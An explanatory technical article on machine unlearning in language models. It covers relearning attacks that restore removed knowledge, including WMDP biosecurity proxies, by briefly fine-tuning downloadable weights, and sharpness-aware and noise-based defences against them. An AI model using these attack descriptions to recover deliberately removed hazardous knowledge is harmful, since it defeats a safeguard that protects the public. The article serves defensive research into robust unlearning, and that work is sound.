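# Sharpness-aware and weight-perturbation unlearning as a defence against relearning attacks

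## What is a relearning attack, and what does it undo?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Developers may want this when a person invokes a legal right to erasure, a publisher objects to a copied book, or a model contains too much information about making pathogens. A large language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can look up the ones that hold a given fact and delete them. Training a new model without the offending data would be a clean solution, but it costs too much for a large model. Researchers therefore fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further on a small amount of data toward a new goal.

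A relearning attack restores the knowledge removed from an unlearned model by briefly fine-tuning it, often on a few dozen examples. This works against most unlearning methods in common use. One family of defences treats the attacker's fine-tuning as a small change to the weights and trains the model so that the knowledge stays forgotten under every such change, or at least a typical one. The best known of these defences uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each training gradient at nearby weights where the loss is approximately highest.

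### What unlearning optimizes

Most methods start from two collections of text: a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, the data on which the model must keep performing. Each gets a loss, a number that training pushes down. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

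Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets. The retain loss $\ell_r$ can be the ordinary training loss, so the methods differ mostly in their forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the crudest choice. It minimises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the forget set, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right text $y$ after a prompt $x$. This reverses ordinary training, which raises that probability, and the loss has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's usefulness quickly drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They attribute this to updates that don't weaken once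 the model has forgotten an example, so the weights keep drifting. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the model's other behaviour. Its simplest form is the objective above with $\lambda = 1$.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. They started from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected half:

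$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot go below zero. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, differentiating the loss gives the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as the text becomes improbable, but it shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor is still two thirds after a thousandfold drop in probability, and it falls to 2% only after a drop by a factor of $10^{20}$. Drops of that size are not unusual for a long answer, because its probability is a product over all its words. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO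 becomes gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that a layer computes for a given input, rather than targeting its output probabilities directly. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) choose a fixed random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and update only three layers of the model, using two loss terms. On forget text, the first term brings the activations at one layer close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where the scale $c$ is large enough that later layers can extract little useful information from them. On harmless text, the second term keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

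### How researchers measure forgetting

Li and colleagues developed RMU alongside WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without including the dangerous knowledge itself, hence "proxy". The unlearning method does not use the questions; for biology, the forget set is a corpus of research papers. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by one point. Fan and colleagues report one minus WMDP accuracy as unlearning effectiveness (UE), so a model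 that has forgotten everything and guesses scores about 0.75 rather than 1.

The MUSE benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Relearning studies mostly use two of its six criteria, VerbMem and KnowMem. VerbMem gives the model the opening of a passage and scores how closely its continuation overlaps with the real one. KnowMem scores how closely the model's answers to questions about the text overlap with the correct answers. PrivLeak tests whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. A model can fail this test if unlearning goes too far, because an abnormally high loss on one book can also reveal that the book was in the training data. The remaining three criteria cover the model's usefulness, large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

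The third common benchmark is *TOFU*. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is to forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from that fine-tuning, so the unlearned model can be compared with one that never trained on the forget set. For each question, they measure how likely the model considers wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. They then test statistically whether the two models' results differ, and call the result of this test forget quality. They measure usefulness separately, on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

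TOFU models learn their facts in a short fine-tuning run, and models in MUSE experiments usually do too. WMDP covers knowledge that a model learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on web-scale text. This difference affects how easily the knowledge comes back.

### The attack

Fan and colleagues write relearning as a search for a change $\delta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

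$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{\mathrm{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta \mid D_f')$$

The relearning loss can be the forget loss with its sign flipped or the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and $D_f'$ is a small part of the forget set. People use the same procedure to adapt a model to a new task.

In a typical case from *Beyond Sharp Minima* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gradient ascent cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.45% to 27.10%, almost to chance. Fine-tuning the unlearned model for two epochs (two passes over the data) on 40-example subsets of the forget set raised accuracy to between 38.17% and 50.77%, recovering 30 to 63% of the loss. NPO did no better in Fan and colleagues' tests on the same model and questions. Its UE fell from 0.74 to 0.57 after one epoch on 20 forget examples, and to 0.39 with 40. The untouched model would score around 0.36.

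The attacker does not need the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used related public text instead. They found open articles on the subjects of selected WMDP questions, had GPT write general paragraphs from them, and made sure that none directly answered a test question. For one question about influenza, a GPT-4 grader scored the original model's answer 8, the unlearned model's garbled answer 1, and the model's answer after relearning on two public articles 8. Relearning on general facts about the main Harry Potter characters likewise brought back memorized passages of the novels.

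Hu and colleagues also retrained models on part of the forget set, leaving out the item they meant to recover. In one example, a model that had unlearned an invented author from TOFU gave a nonsense title when asked for the author's second famous book. After training on questions about only the first book, it gave the second book's correct title. Such attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was shallow, but became harder as unlearning went further. On TOFU, relearning for more than 40 steps made them less effective.

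Relearning attacks can also use data unrelated to the forgotten subject. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on news articles, school mathematics problems and film-review sentences. An attacker might also use retain data, which is enough to revive forgotten classes in some image classifiers. For language models, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares attacks on TOFU that use forget data, retain data or both, and finds that using both recovers the most for every unlearning method. A model can look robust against retain data alone and still return most of the forgotten content once the attacker also has some of the forget set, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing what data the attacker trained on.

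Relearning attacks matter most for models with downloadable weights. Hu and colleagues consider two attackers, one who has the weights and one who can only use a company's fine-tuning service. Li and colleagues point out that the company can easily counter the second by applying unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the model and before serving it. The company can also monitor what customers upload. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't reapply unlearning to that copy or take it back, and an attacker can keep trying with any data and settings. Li and colleagues say explicitly that unlearning on WMDP does not address relearning in open models. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that fine-tuning for an innocent, unrelated task can also reverse unlearning by accident.

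### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

Fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on the forget set may have just taught it the answers to the questions it was then asked. Forty examples are unlikely to cover a whole biology benchmark, but the experiment does not rule this out. Hu and colleagues found the same problem in earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, who ran a relearning attack with the first three Harry Potter books and then asked some questions that those books answer.

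Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has truly removed the answer, then in a world where the answer was 1949 the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In their notation, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can compute that for a real model, so they estimate it with an attack:

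1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some gives no help in guessing the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a part T, which the attacker gets, and a part V, which the attacker never sees.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and measure accuracy on V.

Deeb and Roger call this held-out relearning test retraining on T, or RTT. Since T contains nothing about V, any accuracy on V above chance must come from information still in the weights. The attack can work because the same unlearning run covered both T and V. If that run trained the model to suppress such facts in general, undoing the suppression on T should also undo it on V.

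The experiment used five splits of 157 questions. The attack trained on four of them (T, 628 questions) and was tested on the fifth (V), with the best result kept from six learning rates. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Unlearning used plain text and the attack used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by suppressing a format. The recovery rate is accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at settings that reduced retain accuracy by no more than 5%. The attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, so gentle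 unlearning does not explain the high recovery.

As a control, Deeb and Roger generated random birthdays for random names. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so the attack does not teach the model facts it never learned. When they first fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, which is close to real removal because guessing gives 25%. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason to trust WMDP results more than TOFU or MUSE results when judging whether a method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

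A low score on V does not prove that the knowledge is gone, although a high score proves that it survived. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that relearning the facts in T would not restore those in V. The test also requires independent facts, so it does not work for skills such as programming. Still, it has become a standard check, and it is no easier to pass on newer models. Xiao and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, where RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and relearning on the other 80% of the facts raised it to 54.6%.

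### Weights as a landscape

Why should so little training undo so much? The explanation behind the defences is geometric. Think of a model's weights as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight, and of the forget loss as the height of a surface above that space. The gradient at a point is the direction of steepest ascent, together with how steep it is. Training takes small steps against it, downhill. Curvature is how fast the gradient itself changes as the point moves; with many weights it takes a whole matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, to record it. A low point where the surface rises steeply on all sides is a sharp minimum, and one where it barely rises is a flat minimum. Wu and colleagues measure sharpness as the largest rise within a given distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

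$$S_\rho(\theta) = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \epsilon) - \ell_f(\theta)$$

Suppose two unlearning methods are applied to a model with a single weight, $w$. Both end near $w = 0$, where the forget loss is zero, but the loss around that point is $50w^2$ for one method and $0.5w^2$ for the other. The two look the same on any test of the unlearned model. An attacker then raises the forget loss by gradient ascent, starting at $w = 0.01$ and moving at each step by 0.01 times the gradient. We count the knowledge as recovered once the forget loss reaches 0.5.

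| | Sharp: $50w^2$ | Flat: $0.5w^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature (second derivative) | 100 | 1 |
| Sharpness within distance 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Distance from the bottom at which the knowledge is back | 0.1 | 1 |
| Steps the attacker needs | 4 | 463 |

Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the model in a sharp valley, and that this is the root cause of relearning. They and Fan and colleagues support the claim with plots of the loss as the weights move along two directions. Fan and colleagues plot the prediction loss on the forget set, which is high when the model has forgotten, so their unlearned model sits on a peak instead of in a valley, and the defence is supposed to flatten the peak into a plateau. Two directions out of billions show little of the surface, and a real attacker follows the gradient of a relearning loss, which may not point along either of them. The attacker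 also chooses the step size, and with a step size of 1 instead of 0.01, climbing out of the flat valley takes 7 steps.

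## How is fine-tuning modelled as a worst-case change to the weights?

Fan and colleagues (ICML 2025) turn the defender's goal of reaching a flat valley into a training objective by adding an imaginary attacker to the training problem.

### The attacker inside the objective

They assume that the attacker's relearning loss is the forget loss with its sign flipped. The attacker then tries to raise the very number that the defender tries to lower, and the two problems merge into one:

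$$\min_{\theta}\; \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta \mid D_f)\right] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ to the current weights $\theta$ that raises the forget loss the most, with the length $\|\delta\|_2$ limited to at most the perturbation radius $\rho$. This length is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all the weights. The outer step then adjusts $\theta$ so that the forget loss is low even after $\delta$ is added.

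The forget loss falls as the model forgets, so raising it restores forgotten knowledge. The inner step therefore looks for the nearby weights that restore the most knowledge of the forget set, and the outer step trains the model until even those weights restore little. This assumes that the attacker acts after the defender and can see the weights, as with a downloadable model. The retain loss uses the weights without the perturbation.

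The flipped sign describes relearning more accurately for some forget losses than for others. The match is exact for gradient ascent, which is ordinary training reversed. NPO only rescales each example's gradient, so the direction that raises the loss fastest on one example is still the direction in which plain fine-tuning on it would start. The match is less accurate for RMU, because the activations can move away from its random target without the model recovering anything. RMU's forget loss also depends only on the layers up to the one whose activations it targets. When Fan and colleagues combine the method with RMU, they perturb layers 1 to 7 of the model's 32, so the attacker they model changes only those layers, while a real attacker can fine-tune all 32.

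### From the worst case to one extra gradient

Nobody can search every direction in a space of seven billion dimensions, so the method replaces the loss near $\theta$ with a straight-line approximation. Write $g$ for the gradient of the forget loss at $\theta$. For a small change,

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^\top g$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$. It equals the length of $\delta$ times the length of $g$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

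$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Putting this back into the approximation gives

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|g\|_2$$

To first order, defending against the worst nearby change to the weights means minimizing the forget loss plus $\rho$ times its gradient norm. The gradient norm is the fastest rate, per unit of weight change, at which an attacker can initially raise the loss.

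The gradient of the penalty depends on the curvature of the forget loss. Writing the norm as $(g^\top g)^{1/2}$ and applying the chain rule shows that its gradient is $\mathbf{H}v$, where $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian of the forget loss and $v = g/\|g\|_2$ is the direction of $g$. $\mathbf{H}v$ is the rate at which $g$ changes as the weights move in that direction. The gradient of the penalized loss is therefore $g + \rho\,\mathbf{H}v$.

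A Hessian for seven billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, but the method never builds one. Expanding the gradient itself around $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \rho v) \approx g + \rho\, \mathbf{H}v$$

which is the same expression. An ordinary gradient, taken at the perturbed weights instead of the current ones, already contains the curvature term.

This shortcut comes from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, the paper that introduced SAM. Descriptions of SAM often mention that it drops the second-order terms, which can sound as if it ignored curvature. What it drops is a different term. The perturbation $\delta^*$ depends on $\theta$, because the gradient turns as the weights move, and an exact derivative would account for that turning. The extra piece is, to leading order,

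$$\frac{\rho^2}{\|g\|_2}\; \mathbf{H}\,(I - vv^\top)\,\mathbf{H}v$$

where $I - vv^\top$ removes the part of a vector that lies along $v$. It is small while the gradient is large, but it can matter near a minimum, where $\|g\|_2$ shrinks.

That agrees with what Foret and colleagues saw when they trained an image classifier with and without the term. The two versions' updates pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training and diverged near convergence. The version without the term, which needs less compute, also ended with the lower test error, and they could not explain why.

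### The algorithm

One step of SAM-enhanced unlearning, as Fan and colleagues set it out, goes like this:

1. Draw examples from the forget set and compute the forget gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Rescale $g$ to length $\rho$ and add it to the weights. For a moment the model remembers slightly more.
3. Compute the forget gradient again, on the same examples, at these perturbed weights.
4. Subtract the perturbation to restore the original weights.
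5. Draw examples from the retain set and compute the ordinary retain gradient at the restored weights.
6. Move the weights against the sum of the forget gradient from step 3 and $\lambda$ times the retain gradient.

Ordinary unlearning computes one forget gradient and one retain gradient per step. SAM adds a second forget gradient, so each step takes about 50% more compute when the forget and retain batches are the same size.

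With NPO, the second gradient also changes how much each example counts. The forget text is more probable at the perturbed weights, so NPO scales each example's gradient by a larger factor. An example that the model has apparently forgotten therefore counts for more if a small change to the weights would make it probable again.

An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, illustrates the effect of the extra gradient. The forget loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10x^2 + y^2)$, which is ten times as curved along $x$ as along $y$, and the weights start at $(0.1, 0.1)$ with $\rho = 0.05$.

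| | Steep direction ($x$) | Shallow direction ($y$) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient at the current weights | 1 | 0.1 |
| Perturbation | 0.0498 | 0.0050 |
| Gradient at the perturbed weights | 1.50 | 0.105 |
| Growth of the step | 50% | 5% |

For a loss like this one, SAM multiplies each component of the gradient by $1 + \rho h/\|g\|_2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. The multiplier grows as the gradient shrinks, because the perturbation always has length $\rho$. At $(0.01, 0.01)$, the step along $x$ is almost six times as large as it would be without SAM.

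The straight-line approximation works very well at the first of these points, where it leads to a loss of 0.1176 and the true maximum within the radius is 0.1177. At $(0, 0.1)$, exactly on the shallow axis, the gradient has no $x$ part, so the perturbation moves only along $y$ and raises the loss from 0.0050 to 0.0113. The best attack within the same radius goes mostly along $x$ and reaches 0.0181. A single gradient step can never overstate the worst case, and here it produces less than half of the possible rise.

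### Whether the step lowers curvature

SAM can't flatten the bowl in that example, since its curvature is the same everywhere. It can only find a flatter minimum if the loss has minima that differ in curvature. Take the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+u^2)w^2$ with weights $u$ and $w$. Every point with $w = 0$ is a minimum, and the curvature there is $1+u^2$, so the flattest minimum is at $u = 0$. Ordinary gradient descent stops once $w$ reaches zero, whatever the value of $u$. SAM keeps measuring the gradient about $\rho$ away from $w = 0$, where the loss still slopes down slightly toward smaller $u$. The drift is slow, taking more than 2,000 steps to move $u$ from 1 to 0.5 with $\rho = 0.05$ and a learning rate of 0.1.

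In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved a general version of this for small radii and small learning rates, assuming the minima form a connected smooth surface. If every step uses the whole training set, SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. If every step uses one example, it lowers the sum of all the eigenvalues. For batch sizes in between, the alignment their proof relies on does not always hold.

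Their analysis also suggests why it may help to drop the extra term. An optimizer that kept the term and exactly minimized the loss at the perturbed point would favour minima whose *smallest* nonzero curvature is low. It could leave the steep directions unchanged, for much the same reason that the gradient at $(0, 0.1)$ misses them. Without the term, the gradient at SAM's iterates gradually aligns with the steepest direction, and the perturbation then tests that direction. Wen and colleagues describe this as two approximations that are each misleading alone but happen to give the right effect together.

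The explicit gradient-norm penalty also behaves somewhat differently from SAM in practice. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) compared the two on image classifiers in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*. The penalty's results depended on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function applied inside each layer, while SAM's did not. They attribute this to SAM's finite step, which picks up part of the curvature that the exact Hessian at a single point misses when the activation function has a sharp corner.

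Foret and colleagues reported direct evidence that SAM finds flatter minima in ordinary training. In an image classifier they trained, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at convergence was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

The theory is harder to apply to unlearning. Fan and colleagues argue that training to a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero, drives $\mathbf{H}v$ to zero and so reduces curvature. This argument is not rigorous, because if $g + \rho\,\mathbf{H}v = 0$, then $\mathbf{H}v = -g/\rho$, which is zero only if $g$ is zero, and the direction $v$ is then undefined. When the objective also includes the retain loss, the forget gradient need not be zero at a stationary point, because the retain gradient can cancel it.

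Wen and colleagues' theorem does not fill the gap. It describes a long drift along a set of minima, which an unlearned model never reaches, because NPO's loss approaches its lower bound only as the probability of the forget text goes to zero. The drift also takes on the order of $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the radius. With Fan and colleagues' learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and radius of 0.01, that is a billion steps, and their WMDP runs lasted 125. The estimate leaves out constants that could be large, and a different optimizer would change it, but the difference is so wide that the theorem is hard to rely on here. If SAM flattens the forget loss in so short a run, it probably does so by changing the path the weights take while the loss is still falling. Xiao and colleagues call sharpness-aware defences "largely empirical", which seems fair.

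### Where the method came from

The min-max objective began as a defence against altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers to withstand small changes that an attacker makes to a picture in order to cause a mistake:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

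Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the ordinary training loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes that the attacker may make. This form is attractive because it guarantees that if the loss is small even for the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the network. But training has to find that worst change, and defences trained against a single gradient step had already shown weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues therefore took many small steps and restarted from many random points. The attacks ended at similar loss values, which suggested that much worse changes were at least hard to find with gradients.

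Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added a perturbation of the weights to adversarial training. Changing a picture affects the loss on that example only, while changing the weights affects the loss on every example. Their procedure moves the weights to a nearby point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, and returns to the original weights before updating them. The unlearning algorithm has the same core. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the procedure raised accuracy under attack from 52.79% to 55.39%.

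Foret and colleagues published SAM later the same year, with no attacker in mind. They wanted models that do better on new data, and started from a bound of the form

$$L_{\text{new data}}(\theta) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{training}}(\theta + \epsilon) + h\!\left(\|\theta\|_2^2/\rho^2\right)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. In one typical comparison on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph set with a hundred classes, SAM cut the error rate from 18.8% to 16.5%.

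Weight perturbation was used in unlearning before Fan and colleagues' paper, but to cause forgetting, whereas SAM uses it to test whether the forgetting holds. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Unlearn*, adapted Wu, Xia and Wang's method as a baseline for making image classifiers misclassify chosen pictures. They perturbed the weights repeatedly until the classifier got those pictures wrong, and kept the perturbed weights. On CIFAR-10, using this baseline to forget 16 pictures cut accuracy on the remaining training data from 99.6% to 67%, and forgetting 256 cut it to 9%.

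Fan and colleagues combined the attacker from adversarial training with the gradient from SAM, which takes little compute. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since applied the idea to models that handle both images and text, to remove hallucinations in a way that survives relearning.

Approximating the worst-case weight change with a single gradient step suits accuracy better than security. Wu, Xia and Wang found that one inner step worked about as well as five or ten. Foret and colleagues found that five steps reached a maximum about 3% higher than one step near the end of training on CIFAR-10, but test error barely changed. Both groups perturbed the weights only to improve performance on new inputs, and they didn't expect anyone to attack the weights. A defence against relearning has to hold against the best change an attacker can find. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*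 (2026) describes the inner maximization as simulating the worst-case change that a relearning attacker would apply. This is true of the objective, but the algorithm simulates only one gradient step of fixed length on one batch of forget data. Mądry and colleagues' guarantee doesn't carry over, because a low loss after that step does not rule out a better attack at the same distance.

### Choosing the radius

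In SAM's original use, $\rho$ is a setting to tune for accuracy, and Foret and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a default. In unlearning it is also the attacker's budget, so a larger value ought to protect against larger changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues use 0.01 and compare it with 0.001 and 0.1 on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, with NPO as the base method. The first column of figures gives KnowMem on the retain set, where higher is better. The other two give recall of the forget set after relearning, where lower is better.

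| | Retained knowledge | VerbMem after attack | KnowMem after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO without SAM | 34.71 | 67.52 | 45.33 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.001$ | 37.41 | 70.90 | 42.50 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.01$ | 35.48 | 58.38 | 38.33 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 23.91 | 52.96 | 40.52 |

The smallest radius has little effect. Compared with unlearning without SAM, verbatim recall after the attack is slightly worse and recall of facts is slightly better. At a radius of 0.01, both scores improve and retained knowledge stays about the same as with NPO alone.

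In Fan and colleagues' results, retained knowledge is about a third lower at a radius of 0.1 than at 0.01. They write that a radius of 0.1 disrupts unlearning and keeps the model from forgetting effectively, but both forget-set scores before the attack are 0.00 at every radius, so the model forgets just as completely at 0.1. After the attack, verbatim recall at 0.1 is the lowest of the four, and recall of facts is still below that of plain NPO. A likely reason for the loss of retained knowledge is that a larger radius enlarges the forget gradient, as in the two-weight example, but leaves the retain gradient unchanged, so the same $\lambda$ protects the rest of the model less. If so, raising $\lambda$ along with $\rho$ might recover some of the loss, but the comparison does not test that.

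These figures also show that a developer has to run relearning attacks to choose $\rho$, because all four models score the same on the test of how well they have forgotten. The best value may then depend on which attacks the developer tried.

A perturbation length that works well for one model may not work for another. Wu, Xia and Wang point out that, in a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. A perturbation of fixed length is then relatively small in the first layer and large in the second. They therefore limited the perturbation in each layer to a fraction $\gamma$ of the length of that layer's weights, and found that fractions between 0.1% and 0.5% worked well. At 2% the loss was flattest, but accuracy under attack fell because the network had become hard to train. Fan and colleagues instead set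 one absolute length for all the weights they perturb. Spread evenly over seven billion weights, a length of 0.01 changes each by about one ten-millionth. The actual perturbation is concentrated where the gradient is largest, but it is still very small overall, and the objective gives no reason to expect an attacker to stay within that length.

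## What other methods smooth the forget loss?

At each step, SAM measures the forget loss at one nearby point in the direction of the gradient. Fan and colleagues also tried averaging the loss over random noise, penalizing its gradient, penalizing its curvature, and averaging the weights from different moments in training. Wu and colleagues combine several kinds of perturbation in one algorithm. A more recent method keeps the loss unchanged and replaces the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

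### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing minimizes the average forget loss over Gaussian changes to the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\left[\ell_f(\theta + \sigma u)\right] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $u$ is a vector of independent random numbers, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. In the simplest version, each step draws one $u$, computes the forget gradient at $\theta + \sigma u$, and applies it to the original weights. SAM computes a first gradient to find its direction, but drawing a random direction takes almost no compute, so a step with random noise takes about as long as one in ordinary unlearning. The released model has no noise in its weights.

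A second-order expansion shows what the average adds to the loss. For one draw,

$$\ell_f(\theta + \sigma u) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \sigma\, u^\top g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, u^\top \mathbf{H} u$$

The middle term averages to zero, because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely. In the last term, the product of two different entries of $u$ also averages to zero, while the square of each entry averages to one. Only the diagonal of $\mathbf{H}$ is left, and its sum is the trace, which equals the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This gives the formula that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, start from:

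$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\ell_f(\theta + \sigma u)\right] \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H})$$

The same expansion for SAM's step, with $v = g/\|g\|_2$, is

$$\ell_f(\theta + \rho v) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|g\|_2 + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\, v^\top \mathbf{H} v$$

SAM therefore responds to the slope, and to the curvature in one direction only. Noise ignores the slope and counts every direction equally. In the earlier two-weight example, $\tfrac{1}{2}(10x^2 + y^2)$, the trace is 11. With $\rho = 0.05$ and noise of the same typical length ($\sigma \approx 0.035$), the forget loss rises as follows:

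| | At $(0.1, 0.1)$ | At $(0, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after SAM's step | 0.0626 | 0.0063 |
| Average rise under noise | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Largest possible rise within 0.05 | 0.0627 | 0.0131 |

At the first point, noise misses almost all of the danger because few random directions point up the slope. At the second point, SAM's step misses the steep axis, but that axis accounts for ten elevenths of the rise in loss under noise.

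In a model with billions of weights, random noise is less likely to point in a dangerous direction. Noise of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\rho^2/2$ times the average curvature, while near a minimum the worst change of the same length raises it by $\rho^2/2$ times the largest curvature. If a million out of seven billion directions had a curvature of 100 and the rest were flat, the average would be about 0.014. A developer can compensate with longer noise. Because $\sigma$ applies to each weight, setting it to a typical value of $\rho$ already gives noise much longer than $\rho$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise vector for seven billion weights has a length of about 840.

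Wen and colleagues prove that, among minima and for small radii, minimizing the average rise in loss selects those with the lowest Hessian trace, while minimizing the true worst-case rise selects those with the lowest top curvature. At a given radius, the worst-case rise is never smaller than the average, so bounding the worst case also bounds the average, but not the reverse. This is a reason to minimize the worst case when defending against an attacker. For accuracy on new data, the argument favors the average, because, as they point out, the bound used to justify SAM concerns the average.

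Plain weight noise also has a mixed record in ordinary training. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) found no clear benefit from adding noise before each gradient when fine-tuning pretrained models. One likely reason is that the gradient at $\theta + \sigma u$ contains a term $\sigma \mathbf{H}u$. This term averages to zero over many draws, but in any single step it can outweigh the useful part, which is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Averaging the gradients at $\theta + \sigma u$ and $\theta - \sigma u$ cancels the term but requires computing a second gradient.

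The trace penalizes sharpness only where the forget loss curves upward on average. A model that has memorized a text starts near a low point of the prediction loss on it. Gradient ascent uses the negative of that loss as the forget loss, which therefore curves downward there. Adding random noise to the weights lowers the forget loss because the model then recites the text less well. Smoothing can only start to act as a defence later, once the model is near the peak of prediction loss that Fan and colleagues plot.

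### Penalizing the slope or the curvature

The gradient penalty adds SAM's first-order term to the loss explicitly:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2 + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

SAM gets the curvature term $\rho\,\mathbf{H}v$ from its second gradient, but here the software has to differentiate through the gradient calculation, which takes more memory.

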